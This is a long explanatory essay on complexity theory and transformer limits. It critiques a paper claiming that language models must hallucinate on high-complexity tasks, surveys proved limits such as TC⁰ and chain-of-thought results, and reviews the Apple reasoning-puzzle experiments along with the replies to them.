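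The Sikkas mention in passing another problem that qualifies. Engineers use diagrams called Petri nets to model processes that run at the same time. In 2021, researchers proved that the time needed to decide whether a net can reach a given state grows, in the worst case, like the Ackermann function. This is faster growth than N² · d, and no computer could keep up with it.

The Sikkas don't prove that their tasks involving matrices, shortest paths or delivery routes require more time than the budget. The second sentence of their proof begins with "any task that requires time greater than" the budget. The 1965 theorem doesn't show that these particular tasks do, and if somebody has already shown it, the conclusion follows without the theorem.

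### Slow methods and hard problems

Theorem 1 covers tasks "of complexity O(n³) or higher". Big-O is an upper bound, so this literally includes easy tasks such as finding the largest number in a list, which takes about n steps and therefore at most n³. Sikka and Sikka presumably mean a lower bound, written Ω(n³), because elsewhere they refer to a task's "minimum computational complexity". But for each everyday task, they give only the running time of one method.

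The simplest case is the Sikkas' question of how many strings of length k exist. With two tokens and k = 40, the answer is 2⁴⁰, and six multiplications are enough to find it. Squaring 2 five times gives 2³², and multiplying that by 2⁸, the result of the third squaring, gives 1,099,511,627,776. Listing the strings does have a proven lower bound, since no program can write a trillion strings in fewer than a trillion steps.

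The travelling salesperson problem is less clear-cut. Comparing every route through 20 cities means checking 6 × 10¹⁶ of them, but Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster exact method in 1962. If two partial trips visit the same cities and end in the same place, the longer one can't be part of the best route, so their method drops it. This takes about n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities, or some 420 million for 20 cities, well within the 3 billion operations the paper's formula allows for a 1,000-token prompt.

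The Held–Karp method is still exponential, and by 25 cities it exceeds the formula's budget too. Most computer scientists expect every exact method to exceed it eventually, but they can't prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that supports many claims about which problems are hard. Any argument for hardness that relied on the conjecture now needs a different basis. The disproof does not provide a shortcut for every difficult problem, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

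### How many steps does matrix multiplication need?

The textbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 tables with eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying certain sums of entries and then adding and subtracting the results. The entries can themselves be tables, so one can cut a large table into quarters, apply the trick, cut the quarters again, and so on. Each doubling of n multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight. For n = 1,024, which is ten doublings, the total is about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81 steps.

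Researchers use ω (omega) for the smallest exponent that any matrix multiplication method can approach. According to *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026), Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd showed that ω is below 2.376, and more than three decades of further work changed only the third decimal place of that bound. When the Sikkas posted their paper, the best bound was 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177 in August 2026, with help from a Google DeepMind system that uses AI to improve algorithms.

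OpenAI's AI then lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof gave no explicit method, but Pass (2026) constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. This method multiplies tables of whole numbers in O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for any positive γ.

Lower bounds barely improved in the meantime. The product of two n × n tables has n² entries, so any method needs at least n² steps. According to *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024), no lower bound on the exponent above 2 was known, and many researchers guessed that 2 was the true value. So in July 2025, the claim that matrix multiplication needs n³ steps was already false, and nobody could prove that it needed even n^2.01.

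On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the result includes a bound for each size. For any n from 2 upwards, multiplying two n × n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. For n = 100, this minimum is 15,812, while the textbook method uses a million. The bound covers methods that do exact arithmetic on the entries, whatever the entries are, but does not exclude shortcuts that exploit the digits of particular numbers.

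The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in the field. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes another result from that evening, in which OpenAI's AI improved on the fast Fourier transform. This had been the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies since the 1960s, and hardly anyone had managed to reduce its number of steps, even though a better method was possible.

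Lower bounds for concrete tasks are rare and often weak. On the way to the matrix result, OpenAI's AI proved one for checking whether a list contains any repeats. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this implies a circuit of simple yes-or-no switches for the check must grow slightly faster than the list itself. Go Check Yourself (GCY), a site that re-examines computer-checked proofs, rebuilt the proof and confirmed it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, all earlier bounds of this kind grew only in proportion to the input. To place a task beyond N² · d, the Sikkas would need a lower bound that grows faster than the square of the input's length.

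A suitable example did appear that same week. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table in n², n³ or any other fixed power of n steps. (The permanent is a sum of products of entries, such as a · e + b · c for a table with rows a, b and c, e.) A model limited to N² · d additions and multiplications would therefore fail on large permanents. But the proof came sixteen months after the Sikkas' paper, and it doesn't cover their examples.

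### The size of the task and the length of the prompt

The proof also compares a task that takes n³ steps with a budget of N² · d as if n and N measured the same thing. In the time hierarchy theorem, n is the length of the input, which for a language model is N. The comparison therefore depends on how long a prompt the task needs. Sikka and Sikka remark in a footnote that n is always smaller than N, but they don't consider how this affects the comparison.

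Two n × n tables have 2n² entries, and each entry takes at least one token. With d = 3,000, the figures are as follows:

| n | Tokens needed for the tables | Multiplications, textbook method | N² · d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 192,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |

For n = 100, the budget is 1.2 million times the number of multiplications, and the ratio rises with n. In terms of the prompt length N, n³ is at most (N/2)^1.5, which grows more slowly than N². So even the slow textbook method stays within the paper's budget at every size, and the new lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 doesn't change that.

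The Sikkas argue that a model fails when tables have more rows and columns than its vocabulary has tokens. For Llama, at one token per entry, two such tables would take about 33 billion tokens, about 250,000 times what its context window holds. The largest pair that fits, with a little room for the request, has 255 rows and columns in each table.

Shortest paths look more promising for the paper, because a map can have many junctions and few roads. If the prompt needs only three tokens per junction, the budget of N² · d is 27,000 · n², and the Floyd–Warshall algorithm's n³ steps exceed it above 27,000 junctions. But Dijkstra's algorithm is much faster on such a map. Running it once from each junction finds all the shortest paths in roughly n² · log n steps, which for 27,000 junctions is about 11 billion, compared with 20 trillion for Floyd–Warshall. It would exceed the budget only if log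 n were greater than about 27,000, and the number of junctions would then have over 8,000 digits. If every pair of junctions has a direct road instead, the prompt has to list about n²/2 distances, so the budget grows with n⁴, faster than Floyd–Warshall's n³ steps.

In most of the tasks that exceed N² · d, a short prompt can specify a huge amount of work, such as listing strings or evaluating the Ackermann function.

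Like Wayne, most published critics have focused on the difference between one pass and a whole answer, and haven't discussed any of this. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, an essay on several such results, accepts the theorem as true but restricts it to a single pass without tools. It quotes the theorem in different wording, with N³ in place of n³ and the condition that d is smaller than N.

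That wording is better, because N³ exceeds N² · d exactly when N exceeds d. If d is 3,000, a task that required N³ steps would then be out of reach for any prompt longer than 3,000 tokens. But matrix multiplication would no longer be an example, as it takes at most about N^1.5 steps. For the wording on arXiv, the essay concedes too much, because the proof doesn't establish Theorem 1 even for a single pass.

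### Small tasks, single questions and the word "hallucinate"

As Sikka and Sikka state it, the theorem applies to any n below N, including n = 2. Suppose a user asks a model to multiply two matrices, one with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 and the other with rows 5, 6 and 7, 8. The textbook method takes eight multiplications, and the result has rows 19, 22 and 43, 50. If the prompt has 30 tokens, N² · d is 2.7 million, yet according to Theorem 1 the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". The Sikkas can't have meant this, and the obvious remedy is to restrict the theorem to large n.

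Relying on "large n" creates another problem, because in complexity theory a statement such as "this task takes n³ steps" applies to an infinite family of inputs and not to any single one. For any 20 particular cities, some program simply prints the shortest route, even if nobody knows which program it is. A result about families of inputs therefore can't establish that a model must get a particular prompt wrong. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees only that every program within the time limit gets some inputs wrong, and such a program may still get nearly all of them right.

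Llama also accepts at most 131,072 tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though it has about 670,000 digits. In principle, a program could contain a table with the right answer to each prompt and look it up in about the time it takes to read the prompt. Nobody could build that table, but the time hierarchy theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem limits the number of steps and not the size of the program. Proving limits for a machine with a finite context requires bounds for specific input sizes, such as the n^(9/4)/2 bound for matrices.

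The argument also equates failing at a task with hallucinating. A model with too small a compute budget could reply that it can't work out the answer reliably, which takes a dozen tokens whatever the task. Most people wouldn't call that a hallucination, but the Sikkas' definition includes it because the model didn't carry out the task. Such wide definitions have become common. The blogger Simon Willison has noticed people using the word for any mistake a model makes, and quotes Mike Caulfield, who finds the term "nearly worthless" now. Under a narrower definition, the proof could show at most that the model won't complete the task.

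### A version of the theorem that holds

A weaker theorem is true: any fixed language model with a fixed limit on answer length and no outside tools fails on some problems.

The theorem follows from length alone, because a model that can write at most 128,000 tokens can't list a million strings in one answer. But it also holds for questions with one-word answers. If Llama is set to always pick the most likely next token, it gives the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. We can then ask it whether its reply to this question will be "no", and tell it to answer only "yes" or "no". If it replies "no", the right answer was "yes", and if it replies "yes", the right answer was "no". Another computer can find the right answer by running Llama on the question and reading the reply. This is the argument about D and M again, with a single question in place of a list of programs.

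Picking tokens at random doesn't help. A model that does so will be right at most half the time when asked, "Are you more likely to answer 'no' than 'yes' to this question?"

Questions about the model's own replies are a trick, but a limit on length also limits computation. Llama can perform about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ operations before its context window is full. Suppose a user gives it a program and asks what the program will print after 10²⁰ steps. Many programs have shortcuts. For example, a formula can replace a loop that adds up the whole numbers. But the time hierarchy theorem shows that for some problems no shortcut saves much, and Llama would run out of room long before it finished running a program for one of these. A tool that runs programs would get further, but it will have its own time limit, so the model and the tool together would still fail on some harder problem.

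The argument doesn't depend on transformers or language. It also holds for a chess program that must move within a minute and a spreadsheet that stops calculating after an hour. A person asked whether their own reply will be "no" does no better than Llama. Web Directions makes a similar point about another impossibility result for language models, saying that by its standard a pocket calculator "hallucinates" the Ackermann function.

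The weaker theorem is also little use for predicting how well an agent will do ordinary work. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest return trip among 50 outbound and 50 return flights, where some pairs get a discount. There are 2,500 pairs, and adding and comparing their prices takes several thousand operations. Llama performs more than 6 billion operations for every token. The agent might still book the wrong flight because it misread a date or misunderstood the request, but the theorem doesn't apply to such errors.

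Some real requests contain a very hard problem, such as finding the cheapest possible crew schedule for a large airline. Airlines use specialised programs for this, and they can accept a good schedule that isn't provably the cheapest. An agent that called such a program would need to describe the crews and flights correctly, which is a much smaller task than searching the possible schedules.

Writing software often separates the two kinds of work in the same way, because a short program can take a long time to run. Sikka and Sikka give the textbook method for multiplying matrices in four lines, which work for matrices with ten rows or ten thousand. A model can write those lines in about a hundred tokens and leave the trillion multiplications for the larger matrices to an ordinary processor.

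## What limits of transformers have been proved?

Theorists have proved several limits on transformers, but the Sikkas use none of them. The Sikkas' limit is on how much arithmetic fits into a forward pass, while most of the proved limits are on how many sequential steps fit into one, where each step uses the result of the one before. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs billions of operations per token, but most of them run in parallel, and the model has only 28 layers to run in sequence.

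### Wide but shallow

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), which compares transformers with circuits, contains the best-known result. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, so a single gate can take a majority vote among a million bits. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If all the gates work in parallel, the depth determines how long the circuit takes.

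The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at constant depth. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, up to some fixed power of it, but the depth must stay the same. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the model have about log N bits each, where N is the length of the prompt. That is just enough to record a position in the text. The proof uses the fact that a layer processes all its tokens in parallel, so a threshold circuit of small, fixed depth can compute one layer. The model has a fixed number of layers, so stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

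TC⁰ includes multiplying and dividing whole numbers, as well as sorting, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). It also includes matrix multiplication, one of the Sikkas' main examples. A circuit can compute all n³ products of the textbook method at once, then add up the n products for each entry, with all the entries done in parallel. This takes many gates but very little depth, so in this theory matrix multiplication is an easy task for a single pass.

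### Five cups in a row

A problem that most researchers place outside TC⁰ takes far less arithmetic. Five cups stand in a row, with balls A, B, C, D and E under them. Someone reads out a list of swaps, and you have to say which ball ends up in first place:

1. Swap the first and third cups: C B A D E.
2. Swap the third and fifth: C B E D A.
3. Swap the first and second: B C E D A.

Applying a list of n swaps in order takes n easy steps, each acting on the arrangement left by the earlier ones. Working in parallel reduces the number of rounds. One worker can merge swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while another merges 3 and 4, and they can then merge the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the list, and nobody has found a method that keeps it constant.

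There is probably no constant-depth method for tracking five cups, though there is one for four or fewer. The merging method puts the problem in a class called NC¹, where gates have at most two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹: if TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain everything in NC¹. The puzzle is this hard even though it allows only swaps, because swaps of two objects can produce any rearrangement, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved that following a chess game from a list of moves is equally hard if each move gives only the starting square and the destination.

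The conclusion that no transformer can track the cups in a single pass therefore rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most complexity theorists believe it, but they are far from proving it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out in their August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length). Merrill and Sabharwal's other examples, such as solving systems of linear equations and planning, rest on similar conjectures. The permanent is an exception. Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that a slightly stricter version of TC⁰ does not contain it, and David Chiang has since shown that single-pass transformers fall within that stricter version.

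Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their result is asymptotic, so it applies only to long enough inputs and doesn't specify how long. Llama, for example, accepts 131,072 tokens, and merging that many swaps in pairs takes 17 rounds. The theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that each of Llama's 28 layers could do one round, which would let the model track any list of swaps that fits into its window without writing anything down.

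### Who is John's grandmother?

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a limit closer to everyday language. It concerns function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. To identify somebody's grandparent from a family tree, for example, a model has to find the parent and then the parent's parent. A single attention layer can't do this reliably if the family tree is large enough.

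Their proof replaces the layer with three people. Xavier has a name, say John. Grace has a list of everyone's mother, and Faye has a list of those women's mothers. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace's message is short, since Xavier needs only the name of John's mother, Helen. Faye doesn't know to look up Helen, so her message has to cover her entire list. With n women and n possible mothers there are nⁿ different lists, and it takes n · log₂ n bits to tell them all apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, at least two lists produce the same message, and for some name Xavier will give the wrong grandmother for one of those lists.

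An attention layer is in the same position as Xavier. It makes the new list of numbers for "John" by blending the value lists of other tokens, and the part that comes from Faye's tokens has a fixed size, however many tokens she has. Each of Llama's layers runs 24 copies of attention, called heads, side by side. Each head contributes 128 numbers plus a total weight, at 16 bits per number, so the 24 heads together contribute 49,536 bits. Faye's list needs more bits than that once it has about 4,130 women. With 8,192 women and randomly chosen lists, a single layer of this size would be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

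Llama has 28 layers, though, and two may be enough. The first can copy "Helen" into the numbers for "John", and the second can then look up Helen's mother. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't work for more than one layer. For deeper models they used an argument about memory instead. A program can simulate a forward pass with very little working memory, because it can recompute intermediate numbers instead of storing them. Theorists believe that some problems need more memory than this, including deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. (This conjecture, L ≠ NL, is a counterpart for memory of P ≠ NP.) Finding the shortest path also settles whether a path exists, so the Sikkas' shortest-path example is subject to a conjectured limit on a single pass, but for a reason unrelated to n³.

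Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on the conjecture. Their task is a series of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. A model with L layers can do this only if its layers get wider as the prompt gets longer, at least as fast as some fixed power of the prompt's length. A far narrower model can do the task with L + 1 layers, or with a single layer if it uses chain of thought.

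This was the first limit for multi-layer language models that didn't depend on an unproven assumption, but it applies only to extremely long prompts. For a model with Llama's 28 layers and heads, the prompt's length would have to be a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. In Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, Peng explained that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that problems can also grow until the larger model can't solve them. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that anyone's actual problems are large enough.

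### Written steps as working memory

The cup puzzle becomes easy if the model can write down the arrangement after every swap. Each pass then only has to apply one swap to the latest arrangement, and both are in the text. A longer list of swaps gets more passes, so the number of sequential steps is no longer fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022 that their limit doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

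A year later, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that how much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, the model gains little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the prompt's length, the model can track the cups and do anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one read through the input. If it may grow as any fixed power of the prompt's length, some transformer can solve each problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but no transformer can solve a problem outside P.

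The proof shows how to imitate a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along its tape one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. The token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer never writes out the tape itself, so it has to work out what is in the current cell:

1. Attention adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's present position.
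2. Attention then finds the most recent token from a step when the head was in that same position.
3. The symbol in that token is what the cell contains now.

Suppose the machine writes X in cell 1 and moves right, writes Y in cell 2 and moves right, then writes Z in cell 3 and moves left. The moves add up to one cell right of the start, so the machine is at cell 2. The last token from cell 2 records a Y, so the machine now reads Y, and a fixed set of rules determines the next token. Each pass does this same small computation, however long the tape gets.

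*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar theorem for circuits. By writing T tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can.

These theorems answer the Sikkas' first argument against reasoning models, that the base operation behind each token stays the same. A Turing machine's base operation also stays the same, since the machine only reads a symbol, writes one and moves over by a cell. A fixed base operation is enough if the task can be broken into pieces that fit into it, and the theorem shows that every problem in P can be. If one step of a plan is to multiply two matrices, the model can split that step into smaller ones, down to single digits if necessary.

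The Sikkas' second argument, that reasoning models don't write enough tokens, still stands. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a Turing machine needs only roughly t² + N² steps to simulate a transformer that writes t tokens. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this gives a sound version of the result the Sikkas wanted. A transformer that writes at most N² tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can in about N⁴ steps, so it can't solve some problems that are solvable in N⁵ steps. To solve a problem that takes a Turing machine 2ᴺ steps, a transformer must write at least about 2 to the power N/2 tokens. Training can't change these limits, but as with the original theorem, it remains to be shown which practical problems take that long.

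Merrill and Sabharwal's construction used a slightly idealised form of attention. A 2026 ICLR paper removed that idealisation for the most general case, as Kolaitis and Sengupta report. It proved that transformers with ordinary attention can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens they can write, using numbers whose precision grows slowly as the text gets longer.

Real models have a limited context window, but outside memory can also make up for this. In 2023, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model, to a simple program that stored text and fed it back into the prompt. The model had to apply the rules of a Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. That machine is universal, meaning that it can run any program written on its tape. The model had only a few dozen cases to get right, and Schuurmans didn't have to change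 its parameters. A model in a loop with a memory is a basic agent, and this one could in principle carry out any computation, though extremely slowly.

### What training finds

A limit such as TC⁰ applies whatever the parameters are, and so to every trained model, whereas a proof that transformers can do something shows only that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their construction doesn't imply that transformers can learn to use written steps effectively. Haotian Ye, who proved a related theorem about chain of thought, made the same point to Quanta Magazine.

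Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the proved limits don't rule out a transformer doing it in a single pass. But when Nouha Dziri's team tested GPT-4 in early 2023, it got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right and only 4 percent of products of two four-digit numbers. The team also trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit numbers times three-digit numbers and two-digit numbers times four-digit ones. When tested on four-digit numbers times three-digit ones, it got 2 percent right, probably because it had learned patterns for particular formats and no general method.

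In some cases, transformers do learn through training to solve tasks by writing out the steps. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks that seem to need many steps in a row, including rearrangement puzzles like the one with the cups. Models that had to answer at once needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers solved such puzzles perfectly at every length with a chain of thought, but did no better than guessing when the experimenters erased the chain.

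*Ceiling of a Task* also explains why the erased text must have been part of the model's computation. Each task has a ceiling, the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach. If a model beats that ceiling with a chain of thought, no shallow circuit could have produced the chain. Later tokens must depend on earlier ones, and longer inputs require more of these dependent steps. The model is computing with the chain even if a person can't read it or it is misleading about how the model got its answer.

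Researchers have now proved theorems about learning as well. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that training can produce a step-by-step method that also works on problems longer than those in the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer can lead a model to follow a chain of links one at a time, but not with every set of training data. These theorems make it less surprising that reasoning models work, but they don't predict how well, because both are about simplified models on artificial tasks.

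### How many steps a problem needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt to work out how many written steps different problems require. They studied a simplified form of attention in which each head draws on exactly one token. According to the summary of their results in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list and telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s all require a number of written steps at least proportional to the input's length. The best known methods need only slightly more.

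These figures don't apply directly to commercial models, because ordinary attention blends many tokens at once and might need fewer steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* notes that few such lower bounds exist. Those that do are fairly encouraging for reasoning models, because the required number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, and a budget of a hundred thousand tokens or more can often cover it.

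### Which outputs are possible at all

In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (ICML 2026), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues proved another limit, on which token sequences a transformer can output. A sequence is accessible if some prompt makes the model write it. Because a model stores its numbers with finite precision, it treats prompts with almost identical numbers as the same. For any given prompt length, there are therefore finitely many distinguishable prompts and at most that many outputs. Above a certain output length, which grows in proportion to the prompt length, there are more possible sequences than distinguishable prompts, and the accessible share shrinks exponentially with each further token.

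To test this, Meyer and colleagues kept a model's parameters fixed and searched for the prompt most likely to produce a given text, including prompts made of arbitrary numbers that match no real token. With one to five of these artificial tokens, the models reproduced book passages and random strings up to a certain length, beyond which success dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the prompt's length. The upper limit from their most refined formula was roughly 5 to 11 times higher than what they measured.

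For ordinary prompts, part of this follows from simple counting and applies to any program. There are fewer possible prompts of 100 tokens than texts of 101 tokens, so a program that always gives the same reply to the same prompt can't produce every such text. This matters little, since hardly anyone wants a model that can write every random string.

The more surprising theorem is that a model has only finitely many possible outputs, even with prompts of unlimited length. The Turing machine results avoid this limit by letting the precision grow. The limit is enormous because it rises exponentially with d, the length of the list of numbers for each token. Llama's d is 3,072, and even if each of those numbers could take only two values, the theorem wouldn't rule out any output shorter than about 10⁹⁰⁰ tokens. Meyer and colleagues also trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found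 that copying broke down abruptly on longer ones. They see this as a sign of the same limit, but the longer strings still fitted into the models' context windows, so it seems much more likely that the models hadn't learned a general method of copying.

### Mixing two kinds of layer

Some newer models are no longer pure transformers. Qwen3-Next, an openly available Chinese model, has 48 layers in which attention alternates with a design called Gated DeltaNet. A DeltaNet layer processes text from left to right and updates a fixed-size summary at each token. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves that such a mixture can do something in a single pass that neither design can do alone.

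In the task, the model receives a string of bits followed by a position in the string. It must answer "yes" if either the number of 1s is odd or the bit at that position is a 1, but not both. For the string 10110 and position 2, the answer is "yes" because the string has three 1s, an odd number, and its second bit is 0.

DeltaNet handles the first part easily, by flipping a value in its summary at every 1. But it gets the position only at the end, when it can no longer go back to the string. Unless the summary is about as large as the string, it fails no matter how much it writes afterwards. Attention can fetch the bit at any position, but with numbers of fixed precision it can't tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of 1s unless it writes a number of tokens that grows as some power of the string's length. A model with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can do both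 parts without writing any steps.

Steifer's proofs don't depend on any conjecture, although they use a toy task and slightly simplified layers. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that N² · d measures what a model can do. The work in a DeltaNet layer grows only in proportion to N, so replacing attention layers with DeltaNet layers reduces the computation for a long prompt. Yet on this task, the model that does less computation can answer in one pass, while the pure transformer can't.

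## Do reasoning models break down on long tasks?

The theory of written steps does not refute one of the Sikkas' arguments about reasoning models, that a task may need far more tokens than the model is allowed to write. As evidence, they cite one experiment, in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. The Sikkas single out the Tower of Hanoi, which they say "inherently requires an exponential time computation". The models failed as the puzzles grew, but usually long before they ran out of tokens.

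### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk across and moves the other n − 1 again, onto the top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

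Each of these moves is easy to work out. The player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The player can even tell which disk moves at a given step without working out the earlier steps, by counting how many times the step's number can be halved before it becomes odd and adding one. The number 1,000 can be halved three times, to 125, so step 1,000 moves the fourth-smallest disk. The puzzle takes exponential time only because the list of moves is so long, as with the Sikkas' own task of listing strings.

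### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles and made each one harder by adding pieces:

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | about 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap, by sliding or jumping forwards | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
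| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there too | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | about 30 blocks |

The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on or off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each size. A program checked the answers move by move, and one wrong move counted as failure.

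On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, although most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

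The researchers also put a solution method into the prompt, and the models failed at about the same sizes as before. This is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. For Checker Jumping, the method was a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the solution themselves. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was a complete procedure, but a recursive one, which requires keeping track of many unfinished subtasks.

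The River Crossing result is the hardest to reconcile with the Sikkas' claim. With three pairs, there are only 2⁷ = 128 ways to distribute the six people and the boat between the two banks, by the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), and many of those break the rules. Yet Claude couldn't find the 11 crossings that solve the puzzle, though it almost always managed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of River Crossing for models to learn from. They warn that computational complexity alone doesn't show which puzzle will be harder for a model, but the Sikkas cite their study as evidence that complexity determines what a model can do.

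### Did the models run out of room?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that solutions to the larger puzzles are too long to fit in the space available. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write down, so an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not for 13, which need 8,191 moves. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) similarly describes the collapse as a "resource cliff".

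Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The Apple team gave the larger groups a boat with three seats, which can't get six or more pairs across. The models still scored zero on these puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Neither correction affects the main result. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is 4 percent of the budget. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

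*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a Spanish team, then repeated two of the experiments. For River Crossing, the team used only puzzles that have a solution, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Those large puzzles are easier than they look because they need a boat with at least four seats. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which takes 37 crossings for 20 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The news site The Decoder said the replication confirmed that reasoning models struggle sharply as complexity increases.

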